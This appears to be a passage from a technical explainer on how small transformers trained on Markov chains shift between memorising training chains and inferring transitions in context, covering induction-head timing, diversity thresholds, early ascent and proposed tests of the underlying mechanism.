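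### How training length affects the time of the jump

Because β is the faster of the two, the timing of the jump depends on when β reaches about one. At a growth rate of I × H / (3L), this takes a time proportional to L / H, or about L / ln L. Longer sequences delay the jump because each of the weak correlations behind the biases makes up a smaller part of the average over the sequence.

When the loss covers every position, as in the main experiments, short contexts also contribute, and their gradients are larger. The growth rate of β is then proportional to the average of Hₙ / n over all context lengths n from 1 to L. Since Hₙ ≈ ln n, this average is about (ln L)² / (2L), so the time to the jump is proportional to 2L / (ln L)².

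The table shows what the two formulas imply for the number of training steps, relative to L = 128.

| Training length L | Only the last position trained | Every position trained |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

Training on every position shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Each step also takes more computation on longer sequences, so the total computation needed to reach the jump grows faster with sequence length than the number of steps does.

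Gibson and colleagues confirmed the L / ln L rule in the small network and in a two-layer transformer without the first MLP. They report that the rule for training on every position also holds, provided the optimiser is stochastic gradient descent and position is encoded as a simple bonus for each distance. With more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings, the timing also depends on effects that the theory leaves out.

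Their main experiments fall outside these limits. They use the AdamW optimiser and rotary encoding, which represents distance by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The optimiser probably matters because AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient that is small because L is large need not produce a small step. The plateau doesn't depend on plain gradient descent, since Edelman and colleagues also trained their transformers with AdamW. For the networks in the phase diagrams, where memorising competes with the induction head at finite K, the formulas can at best predict the direction of the effect.

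### Mixing pair counts and single-state counts

The induction head counts only exact matches when its attention scores are very large. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what it calculates when they are moderate. For a Markov chain, the predicted probability of state j is

( e^κ / C + e^β × m(j) + u(j) ) / ( e^κ + e^β × m + u )

Here m(j) is the number of times j followed the current state, u(j) is the number of times j followed any other state, and m and u are the totals over all j. As before, β is the strength of matching. The κ terms appear only if every sequence begins with a special start marker, which carries no information about the chain but can still receive attention.

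Without the marker, the prediction is a weighted average of bigram and unigram frequencies. If a fraction f of the earlier transitions started from the current state, the weight on the bigram frequencies is

(e^β − 1) × f / ( (e^β − 1) × f + 1 )

With ten states, f is about 0.1, which gives a weight of 0.39 for β = 2, 0.84 for β = 4 and 0.98 for β = 6. After training, the weight doesn't depend on context length, because more context adds matching and non-matching positions in the same proportion.

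Very short contexts are an exception because the current state may not have occurred before. After ten states, there is no match about 39 per cent of the time, and the average bigram weight at β = 4 is about 0.54. By 50 states, the weight rises to 0.82, close to its final value. So for a fixed head in a one-step chain, soft matching makes the change from unigram to bigram gradual only over the first few dozen states.

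The switch to counting transitions requires a longer context when the patterns are longer. In a 3-gram source with ten states, an exact match of the last two states occurs at about one position in a hundred, so a context of 100 states contains none about 37 per cent of the time. When there is no exact match, the head relies on positions where just one of the two states matches. Each matching state multiplies a position's weight, so exact matches count for much more than partial ones when they do occur. This resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical language-modelling method that averages the estimates from long and short patterns.

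The start marker makes predictions change with context length in a different way. It adds a fixed pseudo-count to every state, and when β is large, setting κ to β + ln C reproduces the add-one formula of bigram inference. The weight on observed transitions is then v / (v + 10), where v is the number of visits to the current state. This weight rises from 0.5 at 100 states of context to 0.8 at 400. The prediction therefore moves gradually from a uniform guess to bigram frequencies, without a unigram stage.

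D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained transformers use whichever mechanism is available. Without a marker, the transformers mixed patterns of different lengths. With a marker and independently drawn rows, as in the Markov chain task, they used pseudo-counts and matched the best possible predictor. They combined the two mechanisms when the data made longer patterns resemble the shorter ones they contain. The networks were trained only on the last position of each sequence, so β had to suit only one context length.

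In a network partway through the jump, longer context may even favour unigram inference. D'Angelo and colleagues' formula assumes that the first layer attends only to the previous state. At δ = 4, however, that state receives 74 per cent of the first layer's attention at position 20 and only 21 per cent at position 200. Later positions in a long context therefore record the previous state less clearly, which weakens the second layer's matching.

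## From 4 to 2,048 chains: which strategy wins after how much training

When the training set holds a fixed number of chains, K, a network can also lower its loss by storing them. Whether it does depends on K and on the amount of training. Park and colleagues measured this by testing copies of their networks saved during training, for ten values of K from 4 to 2,048, at the standard context length of n = 400.

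### Errors on training chains and new chains

On training chains, the error fell throughout training at every K and was lower when K was smaller. The error on new chains was less regular. At step 839, networks trained on few chains predicted those chains well but new chains badly. As K increased, the error on training chains rose slightly, while the error on new chains fell slowly and then dropped abruptly near K = 64. Above K = 64, the two errors were nearly equal.

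Park and colleagues found the same drop, again with a threshold of 64, when they used the saved copy from each run that did best on new chains instead of the copy from step 839. Because K doubles from one run to the next, they could locate this threshold only to within a factor of two.

If a network's error is the same on its training chains as on new ones, it gains nothing from having trained on a chain. This doesn't show which strategy it uses, because unigram inference and uniform guessing both have equal errors on the two kinds of chain. Park and colleagues therefore added one test of whether the network uses transitions and another of whether it uses stored chains.

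### Testing for transitions by shuffling

In the first test, they shuffle the states of a context from a training chain and measure how much the network's error increases:

Bigram utilisation = ( KL after shuffling − KL before shuffling ) / KL of the stationary prediction

Here KL is the divergence from the true matrix. It is about 0.48 nats for the stationary prediction, which uses each state's exact long-run share. Park and colleagues average the score over many sequences and limit it to the range 0 to 1.

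Shuffling does not change the state counts, so both unigram strategies score 0. By a new calculation from the definitions, shuffling raises an ideal bigram inference predictor's error at n = 400 from 0.10 to about 0.56 nats, which gives a score of about 0.95. Bigram retrieval usually settles on a wrong stored chain, with an error of roughly 0.9 nats, so its score reaches the upper limit when there are more than a few stored chains.

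### Testing for stored chains

For the second test, Park and colleagues draw K fresh chains that the network has never seen, the same number as in the training set. They give the network a context from yet another new chain and work out the transition matrix that its predictions imply. Then they find the closest chain to that matrix in each set:

Proximity = 1 − ( KL to the closest training chain ) / ( KL to the closest fresh chain )

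They average and limit this score in the same way. A network that predicts with an exact copy of a training chain has a numerator of zero and scores 1. A network whose predictions are 0.1 nats from the closest training chain and 0.5 nats from the closest fresh one scores 0.8. A network that uses no stored chains should be about equally far from both sets and score about 0. The two sets must be the same size because a larger set would contain a closer match by chance.

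Together, the two scores separate the four strategies:

| Strategy | Bigram utilisation | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval (1-Mem) | low | high |
| Bigram retrieval (2-Mem) | high | high |
| Unigram inference (1-Gen) | low | low |
| Bigram inference (2-Gen) | high | low |

The proximity test is less sensitive when a retriever averages over many stored chains, because the average isn't especially close to any one of them. This mostly affects unigram retrieval at large K. Also, the shuffled sequences come from training chains while the contexts in the proximity test come from new ones, so a network that retrieved on familiar sequences and inferred on unfamiliar ones could get a misleading pair of scores.

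### Comparing the network with each strategy

Park and colleagues checked the map by measuring the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each of the four strategies. Each strategy's predictions were close to the network's in the region where the two tests had placed that strategy. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence gave nearly the same regions.

Gibson and colleagues reproduced the map with their own networks and a somewhat different comparison. They averaged the divergence over all positions in sequences of 256 states and gave training chains and new chains equal weight. Unlike the two tests, this comparison covers both kinds of chains for every strategy.

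### The map at low, middle and high K

The table outlines the course of training at n = 400. The boundaries between rows are approximate, and K = 32 lies near the first boundary.

| Number of chains | Before about 600 steps | Soon after | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 | Unigram inference, then unigram retrieval | Gradual change to bigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
| 64 to 1,024 | Unigram strategies | Bigram inference | Gradual return towards retrieval |
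| 2,048 | Unigram strategies | Bigram inference | Bigram inference |

When the number of chains K is low, the error on training chains starts to fall well before step 600 because unigram retrieval develops early. Bigram retrieval then gradually replaces it and is very stable at K = 4. These networks never go through a phase of bigram inference, so their predictions on new chains generally stay poor.

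The error on new chains can still change direction during training. At K = 16 it rose and then fell, and at K = 8 it rose, fell and rose again. The map shows only the dominant strategy, so a network's mixture of strategies can change while the network stays within one phase.

*Middle K.* With 64 or more chains, the networks start to rely much more on transitions at about step 600, and their error falls on both kinds of chain. With further training, they slowly return to retrieval, which is more accurate on the training chains.

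The stage before step 600 is harder to classify. Park and colleagues say that networks trained on a medium number of chains start closer to retrieval. In Gibson and colleagues' comparison, early predictions are closest to unigram inference at almost every K. The two unigram strategies predict similarly when K is large, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

With K = 2,048 chains, the network changes from unigram strategies to bigram inference and keeps using it until training ends. Bigram retrieval has not noticeably appeared by then, though it might in a longer run.

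### Why bigram inference appears at the same time

Bigram inference appears after about 600 steps whether the training set has 64 chains or 2,048. Gibson and colleagues also found that the timing of the jump does not depend on K once K is large enough for the jump to happen.

The number of times the network has encountered each chain varies a great deal over this range. With batches of 128 sequences, the averages are:

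| K | Sequences per chain by step 600 | Sequences per chain by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19,200 | 3.5 million |
| 64 | 1,200 | 216,000 |
| 2,048 | 38 | 6,700 |

The jump happens at almost the same point in training even when exposure to each chain differs by a factor of 32. This fits the explanation of the induction head given for unlimited chains, in which the network learns from correlations that all the chains share, so every sequence helps it learn the head, whichever chain produced it.

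Even 38 sequences of 512 states include about 1,900 transitions out of every state, enough to estimate each row of a chain's transition matrix to within about 0.002 nats. So at K = 2,048, a lack of data about each chain can't explain why retrieval fails at step 600. But the sequences carry no labels, so the network has to learn to tell 2,048 chains apart while it is still learning their transition probabilities.

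According to Park and colleagues, optimisation limits the appearance of bigram inference, because it needs a certain number of steps and hardly depends on K. Data diversity limits the appearance of bigram retrieval, which becomes harder as K grows.

The map can't show whether the induction head is absent below 64 chains or merely unused. Retrieval may lower the loss so early that the head never forms, or the head may form without visibly affecting the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest blocking bigram retrieval to find out, but they had no way to do so. Gibson and colleagues attribute this boundary to a race between circuits.

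### A slice at one context length

The steps-by-K map is a slice through the full diagram at n = 400, and the same saved networks can produce a different map when tested on shorter sequences. A map at n = 20 would also lack one boundary, because at that length the two bigram strategies' predictions are still too similar at K = 2,048 for the tests to distinguish them. Gibson and colleagues' version mixes all lengths up to 256 and has the same broad regions, so the pattern across K does not depend on testing at exactly 400 states.

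### An earlier threshold in linear regression

The idea of a diversity threshold comes from work on a different task, linear regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on many regression problems. Each problem had eight hidden numbers, and the network had to predict a noisy sum of eight inputs weighted by those numbers. It received up to 16 examples per problem.

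They compared the networks with two ideal predictors, one for retrieval and one for inference. The retrieval predictor averages over the hidden lists in the training set, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The inference predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden list from the examples alone and is optimal for new problems.

With up to about 64 training problems, the networks closely matched the retrieval predictor. Their performance moved smoothly towards ridge regression as the number of problems increased. When Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences without adding problems, a threshold appeared between 16,384 and 32,768 problems. The extra training moved networks below the threshold towards retrieval and those above it towards ridge regression, even though retrieval would have given the latter a lower training loss.

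This threshold differs from the 64 chains in Park and colleagues' map, which is the smallest K at which bigram inference appears at all, even if the network later loses it. Raventós and colleagues also saw networks below their threshold approach ridge regression and then move away from it. By their definition, the Markov chain networks that return to retrieval are still below the threshold, so the threshold would be above most of the middle range of K.

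The effect of training time also depends on which of the two definitions is used. In the Markov chain task, more training raises the K needed for good predictions on new chains, because networks trained with intermediate K return to retrieval. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network for up to 2 million steps and found that quadrupling the training time did not move its threshold, which was between 2,048 and 4,096 problems.

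Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that more training above the threshold only brings the network closer to the generalising solution, ridge regression. In their regression runs of 100,000 steps, the network approached both solutions, and with 256 or 512 problems it approached the memorising one faster. Both findings can be true, because a network can move closer to ridge regression while moving even closer to the memorising solution. They expect memorisation to prevail eventually at every number of problems they tested, but they are extrapolating beyond the training they ran.

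### Changing the network and the data

Park and colleagues repeated the Markov chain experiment with one part of the setup changed at a time. The boundary where bigram inference first appears moved by different amounts:

| Change from the standard setup | Smallest K at which bigram inference appears |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Learned position embeddings instead of rotary encoding | 256 |
| 16 hidden units in each MLP instead of 256 | 32 |
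| 1,024 hidden units in each MLP | Above 64 |
| 1 or 16 attention heads | Little change |
| Vectors of 256 numbers instead of 64 | 1,024 |
| Two states instead of ten | Almost never appears, even at 2,048 |

Both retrieval strategies do better with wide MLPs and are suppressed by narrow ones. Park and colleagues had expected this, because earlier work suggested that transformers store memorised information in their MLPs. Edelman and colleagues showed with attention-only networks that a statistical induction head doesn't need MLPs, so shrinking the MLPs should harm bigram inference less. The result doesn't separate storage capacity from learning speed, though, because a wider MLP has room for more chains and may also learn them in fewer steps.

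*Position encoding.* A learned position embedding gives each position its own trained vector. Unlike with rotary encoding, the network has to learn which positions are neighbours before it can count transitions. Bigram inference appears much later, and unigram retrieval takes up more of the map. At K = 128, the network used unigram retrieval for a long time before either bigram strategy appeared.

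This change quadruples the K needed for bigram inference without adding storage for chains, so the boundary can't depend on storage capacity alone. When the model learns to count transitions later, retrieval has more time to develop first.

Park and colleagues also gave the network a separate token for each of the 100 possible transitions, plus ten tokens for the opening state. The network could then count transitions by counting single tokens, without using attention to combine neighbouring states. With these tokens, the unigram retrieval phase disappeared. Bigram retrieval was already more accurate on the training chains, and the new tokens removed the extra difficulty of learning it. This suggests that unigram retrieval comes first in the standard setup because state counts are easier to learn than transition counts.

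Park and colleagues attribute the near absence of bigram inference with two-state chains to how easy these chains are to store. A set of 2,048 two-state chains has 4,096 free transition probabilities, about as many as 46 ten-state chains, and the usual threshold is 64 chains.

However, two-state chains also make the strategies hard to distinguish. A set of 2,048 chains covers the possible pairs of probabilities so densely that about ten stored chains still fit the context well after 400 states (a new estimate from the definitions). Their average is close to what bigram inference predicts. A network that retrieves would then also do well on new chains, so the disappearance of the inference phase has little practical effect with this many chains.

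Storage capacity also gives the wrong prediction for the regression task. If the number of values to store determined the threshold, longer hidden lists would lower it. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the list length, from about 16,000 problems at eight numbers to 65,000 at 32. They also lengthened the context at the same time and defined the threshold differently, so the comparison is rough.

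### Does a larger network favour inference or retrieval?

Park and colleagues found that using vectors of 256 numbers raised the smallest K for bigram inference sixteenfold, and concluded that wider networks favour retrieval. They saw no reason why a wider network could not form an induction head, so they inferred that it learns retrieval relatively faster.

This appears to contradict what Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, that networks had to be large to learn a method that works on new tasks. They made many classification tasks from the same images of handwritten digits by randomly transforming the pixels and reassigning the labels. The transformer received a series of labelled examples from one task and had to classify the next image.

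With few tasks, their networks memorised all of them and did not improve as they received more examples. With more tasks, the networks used the examples to identify the training task. They learned unseen tasks from examples only with at least 8,192 training tasks and a large enough network.

The change between the last two behaviours was abrupt in individual runs. For each of several task counts, Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 networks from different random starts. Near 6,000 tasks, some networks memorised and others generalised, with almost none in between.

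Park and colleagues first found a similar result with Markov chains. They trained networks of different widths for 10,000 steps each, and the networks predicted new chains well only if they were wide enough and had trained on enough chains. They then gave every network the same amount of computation, estimated as six operations per weight per training token. Under this condition, the networks no longer needed a minimum width, and smaller ones developed bigram inference more readily.

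The two comparisons give narrow and wide networks very different amounts of training. The number of weights in the attention layers and MLPs grows with the square of the width, so the approximate figures are:

| Width | Steps with equal computation | Relative computation with equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 430,000 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 108,000 | 1 |
| 128 | 27,000 | 4 |
| 256 | 6,700 | 16 |

Wider networks learn in fewer steps. If all networks train for the same small number of steps, wide ones learn to count transitions but narrow ones may not, so width seems necessary for inference. With equal computation, narrow networks train for enough steps to learn inference too, and the main remaining effect of width is that wide networks memorise more easily.

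At equal computation, a network of width 32 trains for about 64 times as many steps as one of width 256. Longer training gives a network more time to return to retrieval, yet the narrower network is still more likely to use bigram inference, which makes the equal-computation result more convincing.

Park and colleagues argue that Kirsch and colleagues' result also comes from confusing size with learning speed. This is an inference from another task, since Park and colleagues did not retrain the image classifiers with equal computation. It is plausible, because Kirsch and colleagues found long plateaus in training. After 50,000 steps, some of their networks had neither memorised nor generalised, and they noted that more training might change this.

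The plateaus also became longer as the number of tasks increased, whereas in the Markov chain task bigram inference appears at almost the same step for every K from 64 upwards. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that their networks need to memorise a little before they can generalise, and that more tasks make this harder. When learning time depends on the number of tasks, a comparison at a fixed number of steps is even harder to interpret.

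However, comparing networks after equal steps doesn't always favour the larger ones. Raventós and colleagues compared regression networks after 500,000 steps and found that adding width or depth to a small network raised the number of problems it needed to generalise. In their larger network, extra width made no difference. This agrees with Park and colleagues' conclusion, even though the comparison used equal steps. The result depends on whether the smaller networks have had enough training to learn the generalising method at all.

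Kirsch and colleagues also found that, across several kinds of network, the ability to learn from examples depended more on the memory available while processing a sequence than on the number of weights. In a transformer, this memory grows with the size of the vectors that attention compares, the number of layers and the length of the sequence. A larger network could therefore improve inference by keeping more information about the current context, even without storing more tasks. Neither of Park and colleagues' comparisons isolates this effect.

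### Thresholds in both network size and number of chains

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* also found a minimum size on Markov chains. Its experiments used 30 states, vectors of 8 to 512 numbers, and 1 to 10,000 training chains. The rows of the transition matrices came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which gives most of the probability to a few next states. Each network had two layers and trained for 10,000 steps on sequences of 1,000 states.

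With few chains, the networks memorised them, and their loss on new chains rose during training, especially in the wider networks. With many chains, networks with vectors of up to 32 numbers learned neither the training chains nor a method for new ones, and their attention stayed mostly uniform. Wider networks switched suddenly from memorising to estimating transitions, and their attention developed the pattern of an induction head.

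The narrow networks may have failed because they needed more training, as Park and colleagues' argument suggests, since all the networks trained for the same number of steps. Their vectors may also have been too small for the task, since the limit of 32 is close to the number of states. Park and colleagues' networks of width 32 learned bigram inference, but with only ten states. Training the narrow networks on 30 states for much longer would help to separate the two explanations.

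## Longer context on unfamiliar and shuffled sequences

The maps of training steps against K show each network's results at one context length or averaged over many. To isolate the effect of context length, Park and colleagues varied n in saved networks without changing their weights. More context always lowered the error on training chains, whether there were 16 or 64, but sometimes raised it on new chains and shuffled sequences.

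Many networks seem to keep the same strategy as the context grows, and their error changes because that strategy becomes more or less accurate. Park and colleagues plotted error against context length for networks from different phases, on both training chains and new ones. Each network's error followed that of the dominant strategy in its phase, and the match was very close for bigram inference.

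The exceptions come from networks that combine two strategies. These exceptions resemble two effects from research on language models, where the context is a series of worked examples instead of a sequence of states. Error figures without a named source are new calculations for ideal predictors with C = 10.

### One example can be worse than none

Brown and colleagues (2020) tested the large language model GPT-3 on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) reports that GPT-3 got 76.2 per cent right with no examples, 72.5 per cent with one and 86.4 per cent with several. This pattern, in which the error rises before it falls, is called early ascent.

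Xie and colleagues found the same pattern on artificial data in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They generated each training sequence from a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose hidden states produce the visible tokens. To predict well, a network has to infer which model generated the sequence. Xie and colleagues attributed the dip to the structure of a prompt with examples, which at first interferes with the network's predictions.

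Lin and Lee offer a different explanation, which is that a few examples can lead a model to retrieve the wrong skill. They gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple, the Korean translation of that question, and then an English question about the colour of a banana. GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that bananas are yellow, when it should have translated the second question.

Their mathematical model uses linear regression. Each task is a rule w that turns an input x into a label y, and the training tasks fall into groups. For instance, one group might have slopes near +1 and inputs near +1, and another slopes near −1 and inputs near −1. The best possible predictor does two things with the examples in its context. It changes the weight on each group according to how well the group fits, and it shifts each group's central rule towards the rule in the context. For a single input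 number, the centre w₀ of a group becomes, after m examples,

( w₀ + m × δ × average of xy ) / ( 1 + m × δ × average of x² )

where δ is the variance of the rules within a group divided by the variance of the noise in the training labels. If x² averages 1, the centre has moved a fraction mδ / (1 + mδ) of the way to the true rule. With δ = 0.01, that is 9 per cent after 10 examples, half after 100 and 91 per cent after 1,000.

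The weights on the groups can change much faster, because each example multiplies the odds between two groups. The predictor therefore settles on a group long before it learns the rule in the context. Lin and Lee prove that early ascent happens when the groups are tight enough and the group most like the context has a rule that predicts worse than the predictor did with no examples. In one of their simulations, a misleading group gained weight until the context reached 32 examples, and the error began to fall only after that.

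### Early ascent with 16 and 32 chains

Park and colleagues found early ascent, where error on a new chain rises and then falls as the context gets longer, in a network trained on 16 chains for 26,357 steps, about a quarter of the full training run. In their summary of the results, they instead give the number of chains as 32, with enough training for bigram retrieval to dominate in short contexts. Both numbers are below the 64 chains at which bigram inference appears in the standard setup.

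They attribute the curve to a change of strategy. In short contexts, the network uses bigram retrieval and settles on a stored chain that is wrong for the sequence. (With ten states, the best-fitting stored chain usually predicts worse than an average over all the stored chains.) In longer contexts, the network uses unigram inference and recovers the lost accuracy.

Here is how large the rise and fall should be if this explanation is right:

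| Prediction for a new chain, K = 16 | Error in nats |
|---|---|
| Average of the 16 stored rows, with almost no context | 0.55 |
| The stored chain that bigram retrieval settles on | about 0.75 |
| Unigram inference at n = 100 | 0.53 |
| Unigram inference at n = 400 | 0.49 |
| Bigram inference at n = 400 | 0.10 |

After the recovery, the network performs about as well as it did at the start. At 400 states, its error would be only 0.04 nats below that of a uniform guess, although the same context contains enough information to reduce the error to 0.10 nats.

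The small difference also makes it hard to be sure that unigram inference is responsible. A network that stopped relying on any one stored chain and went back to averaging all 16 would end at 0.55 instead of 0.49, and the two sets of predictions would be less than 0.1 nats apart. The fall in error is good evidence that the network stops using the wrong chain, but weaker evidence about what it does instead.

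Lin and Lee's explanation applies only partly here. In their simulation, the predictor first picked the wrong group although a better one was available. With ten-state chains, even a perfect choice among the stored chains helps little. The predictor in the regression model also goes on to learn the new rule, and its error keeps falling, whereas the Markov chain network learns nothing beyond the state frequencies.

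### Random labels and the limits of retrieval

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues gave language models examples with random labels. The models did almost as well as with the correct labels, which suggests that the examples mainly helped them recognise a task they could already do.

Lin and Lee predicted that this would stop working with enough examples because the model would begin to learn from the wrong labels, an effect they call bounded efficacy. For labels that follow a consistent but wrong rule, they prove an upper bound on the error. Some terms in the bound shrink exponentially with the number of examples m, as retrieval finds the familiar task. Another term grows roughly as (mδ)² until it levels off, as the predictor fits the wrong rule.

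They tested this on GPT-4 with examples of a biased form of addition, whose answers differ from the ordinary sums. Converted from their error rates, the percentages of answers that fit each rule were:

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 25.0 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 50.7 | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| Biased addition | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 39.5 | 75.6 | 83.2 |

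With one or two examples, GPT-4 mostly recognised the task as addition and added correctly. With eight or more, it mostly followed the biased rule.

Lin and Lee also repeated Min and colleagues' experiment with random labels, using models that accept longer prompts. The error started to rise after far fewer examples than it did with correct labels. Park and colleagues credit Min and colleagues with observing bounded efficacy, but Lin and Lee write that nobody had reported it before, because the earlier experiments stopped at 32 examples.

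### Shuffled states

Shuffling a sequence from a Markov chain is much like giving examples random labels, because the state frequencies can still identify a stored chain but the transitions are wrong. Park and colleagues gave a network shuffled contexts of increasing length and compared its predictions with the original chain's transition matrix. The error fell at first, but with more context it stopped improving and rose slightly.

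They attribute the fall to unigram retrieval, which can find roughly the right chain despite the shuffling. They argue that bigram inference takes over in longer contexts and learns the false transitions. They describe the error as out-of-distribution, but their explanation works only if a stored chain produced the states before the shuffling, because otherwise unigram retrieval would have no right chain to find.

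The ideal predictors show why the change does harm. The error of unigram retrieval would keep falling towards zero as it identified the chain. Bigram inference starts at 0.53 nats, the error of a uniform guess, and rises to about 0.6 at 50 to 100 states because it fits chance differences between ten short lists of successors. Its error is still about 0.56 at 400 states and can never fall below 0.48. A network that moves from unigram retrieval to bigram inference therefore stops improving at a much higher error than it could reach using the state frequencies.

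The order in which the network uses the two strategies is harder to explain. On ordinary sequences from 64 training chains, ideal bigram inference is slightly more accurate than unigram retrieval in short contexts, with an error of 0.48 nats against about 0.51 at n = 10. Unigram retrieval catches up only after roughly a hundred states. If the network used whichever strategy was more accurate on training chains at each length, it would use bigram inference first.

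An induction head needs an earlier copy of the current state, and a context of ten states lacks one about 39 per cent of the time. This may be part of the explanation, since it could favour retrieval during the first few dozen states. But missing copies are rare by n = 50, so they can't explain a later change.

### How training and K move the change

Park and colleagues mapped the error against context length and training steps for two values of K. With 16 chains, the error on new chains rises and falls along both axes. Early ascent appears only after enough training for bigram retrieval to dominate short contexts, so networks saved early in training should not show it, because they still use unigram strategies at every context length.

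With 64 chains, the main changes occur over the course of training. The drop in error near step 600 is much sharper than any change in the map for 16 chains.

A network must have both unigram retrieval and bigram inference to show the change on shuffled sequences. On the map at n = 400, these strategies meet at around 600 steps for K of 64 or more, so networks from about that stage are the most likely to show it. Before then, the network can't yet make much use of transitions, so shuffling does little harm. Park and colleagues compare this earlier stage to Min and colleagues' finding about random labels.

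These results show which combinations of K and training produce each effect, but they don't give a rule for the context length at which the error changes direction. Finding one would require measuring that length for several values of K and several checkpoints of each network.

### What changes inside the network

It is natural to say that such a network switches strategy, but at least three different processes could produce the same curves.

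The network could be a single Bayesian predictor whose prior covers several kinds of explanation for the sequence. A longer context would then move the posterior from one kind to another, while the method stayed the same. Lin and Lee's predictor works this way. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, by Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, studies chains in which the number of past states that matter can vary. The optimal predictor for these chains, a data-compression algorithm called context-tree weighting, also works this way. It averages over the possible structures, so it can come to rely on longer patterns as the evidence for them grows, without a separate step that chooses a method.

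Alternatively, the network could average its strategies with weights that depend only on the context length. It would then use the same weights for all sequences of 400 states, whether they came from a training chain, a new chain or a shuffled one.

The last possibility is that separate circuits carry out the strategies, and some feature of the context determines which one controls the output. Park and colleagues mention, as a possibility for future work, a circuit that triggers one strategy preferentially on training chains. The circuits may not divide neatly into one for memory and one for context. On a different task, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the strategy that remained after long training was a hybrid of the two.

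### What the curves rule out

The results for 16 chains are strong evidence against weights that depend only on context length. If the network moved from pure bigram retrieval to an even mixture with unigram inference as the context grew, its error on new chains would fall from about 0.75 to about 0.55 nats, as early ascent requires. But its error on training chains would rise from nearly zero to about 0.17 nats, and Park and colleagues found that this error always falls with more context. The network must therefore treat new chains and training chains differently at the same length.

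Some Bayesian predictors would recover on a new chain as the context grows, but the one that is optimal for the training data would not. That predictor is bigram retrieval, and its prior covers only the stored chains, so it would settle on a wrong chain and keep using it. The network does recover in longer contexts, so it must be using a different strategy there.

Suppose instead that the prior gives a small weight to the hypothesis that states are independent draws with unknown frequencies, which leads to unigram inference. On a new chain, predicting from the long-run state frequencies gives an average loss of 2.26 nats per state, while the best-fitting of 16 stored chains gives about 2.6. Each further state therefore shifts the evidence by about 0.3 nats towards unigram inference. Even with a prior weight of one in a million, the hypothesis would outweigh the stored chains after about 50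 states. On a training chain, the correct stored chain has a loss of only 1.93 nats, so the evidence favours that chain and the network keeps retrieving it.

This version accounts for the rise, the fall and the steady improvement on training chains, but only if the network can't do bigram inference. If the prior also covered all possible transition matrices, bigram inference would overtake both alternatives on a new chain, and the error would fall towards 0.10 instead of 0.49. It is plausible that the network can't do bigram inference at K = 16, where networks never go through a phase of it. The small weight on unigram inference could be left over from early training, when that strategy dominated, but nobody has shown this.

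Another test by Park and colleagues counts against the idea that the network is a Bayesian predictor that can still use bigram inference when needed. They gave networks a context that repeated the states 0, 1, 2, which a chain with flat Dirichlet rows would almost never produce. A network in the bigram inference phase continued the pattern correctly. After further training returned the network to bigram retrieval, it followed the stored chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one in three.

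After 60 states of the repeated pattern, bigram inference would typically have predicted the context tens of nats better than the best of 64 stored chains, which is overwhelming evidence against the stored chains. A predictor that weighed this evidence correctly would have returned to bigram inference unless it had given inference almost no prior weight. The network either no longer had a working version of bigram inference or had no way to use it.

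The shuffled sequences are less informative, because both a Bayesian predictor and a mixture that depends on length could move towards bigram inference. Once retrieval has identified a chain, it keeps using that chain's transition matrix, which no longer applies after shuffling, and its loss averages 2.74 nats. Bigram inference has a loss of between 2.3 and 2.4 nats, because its estimates from the context reflect how little the next state depends on the current one. Each shuffled state therefore adds an average of 0.3 to 0.4 nats of evidence for bigram inference, which would move a Bayesian predictor towards it. A mixture whose weights followed a fixed schedule would move the same way regardless of the evidence.

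The curves measure only the network's outputs, so they can't show whether the network uses separate circuits. A gate that responds to the evidence could produce exactly the same outputs as a single Bayesian predictor.

### Measurements that could decide between them

Park and colleagues estimate how much each strategy contributes with a method they call linear interpolation of algorithms (LIA). It fits the network's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies' predictions, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. They used 300 independent training chains for the fit, and their standard context length was 400. The formula has one set of weights for each saved network, and they do not describe separate fits for different lengths. Their claim that the mixture of strategies changes with context length is therefore based on the shapes of the error curves, not on measured weights.

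The next step is to fit the weights separately for training chains, new chains and shuffled sequences at, say, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400 states. The three kinds of sequence will have the same weights at each length if length alone matters, but their weights will diverge as the context grows if the network responds to evidence. Fits at the shortest lengths would be imprecise because some of the strategies still make nearly the same predictions there.

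A stricter test would keep the length fixed and change the evidence. For example, the new chains could be mixtures of a stored chain and a random one, in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent. For each context, the likelihoods determine the log odds a Bayesian predictor should assign to retrieval over inference. If the network weighs them the same way, the log ratio of its fitted weights should rise one for one with those log odds, regardless of n. A network with a crude gate might also respond to the evidence, but with the wrong slope or a sudden jump at some threshold.

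To find out whether the strategies have separate circuits, researchers would have to intervene in the network, for example by disabling the parts that matter for predictions on new chains in short contexts and then testing the same network in long ones. If retrieval and inference run on separate circuits, the long-context predictions should stay accurate. If they fail too, the strategies share at least some parts. Park and colleagues suggest similar causal experiments to check their reading of the attention patterns.

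## Sixty-four chains: bigram inference appears, then gives way to retrieval

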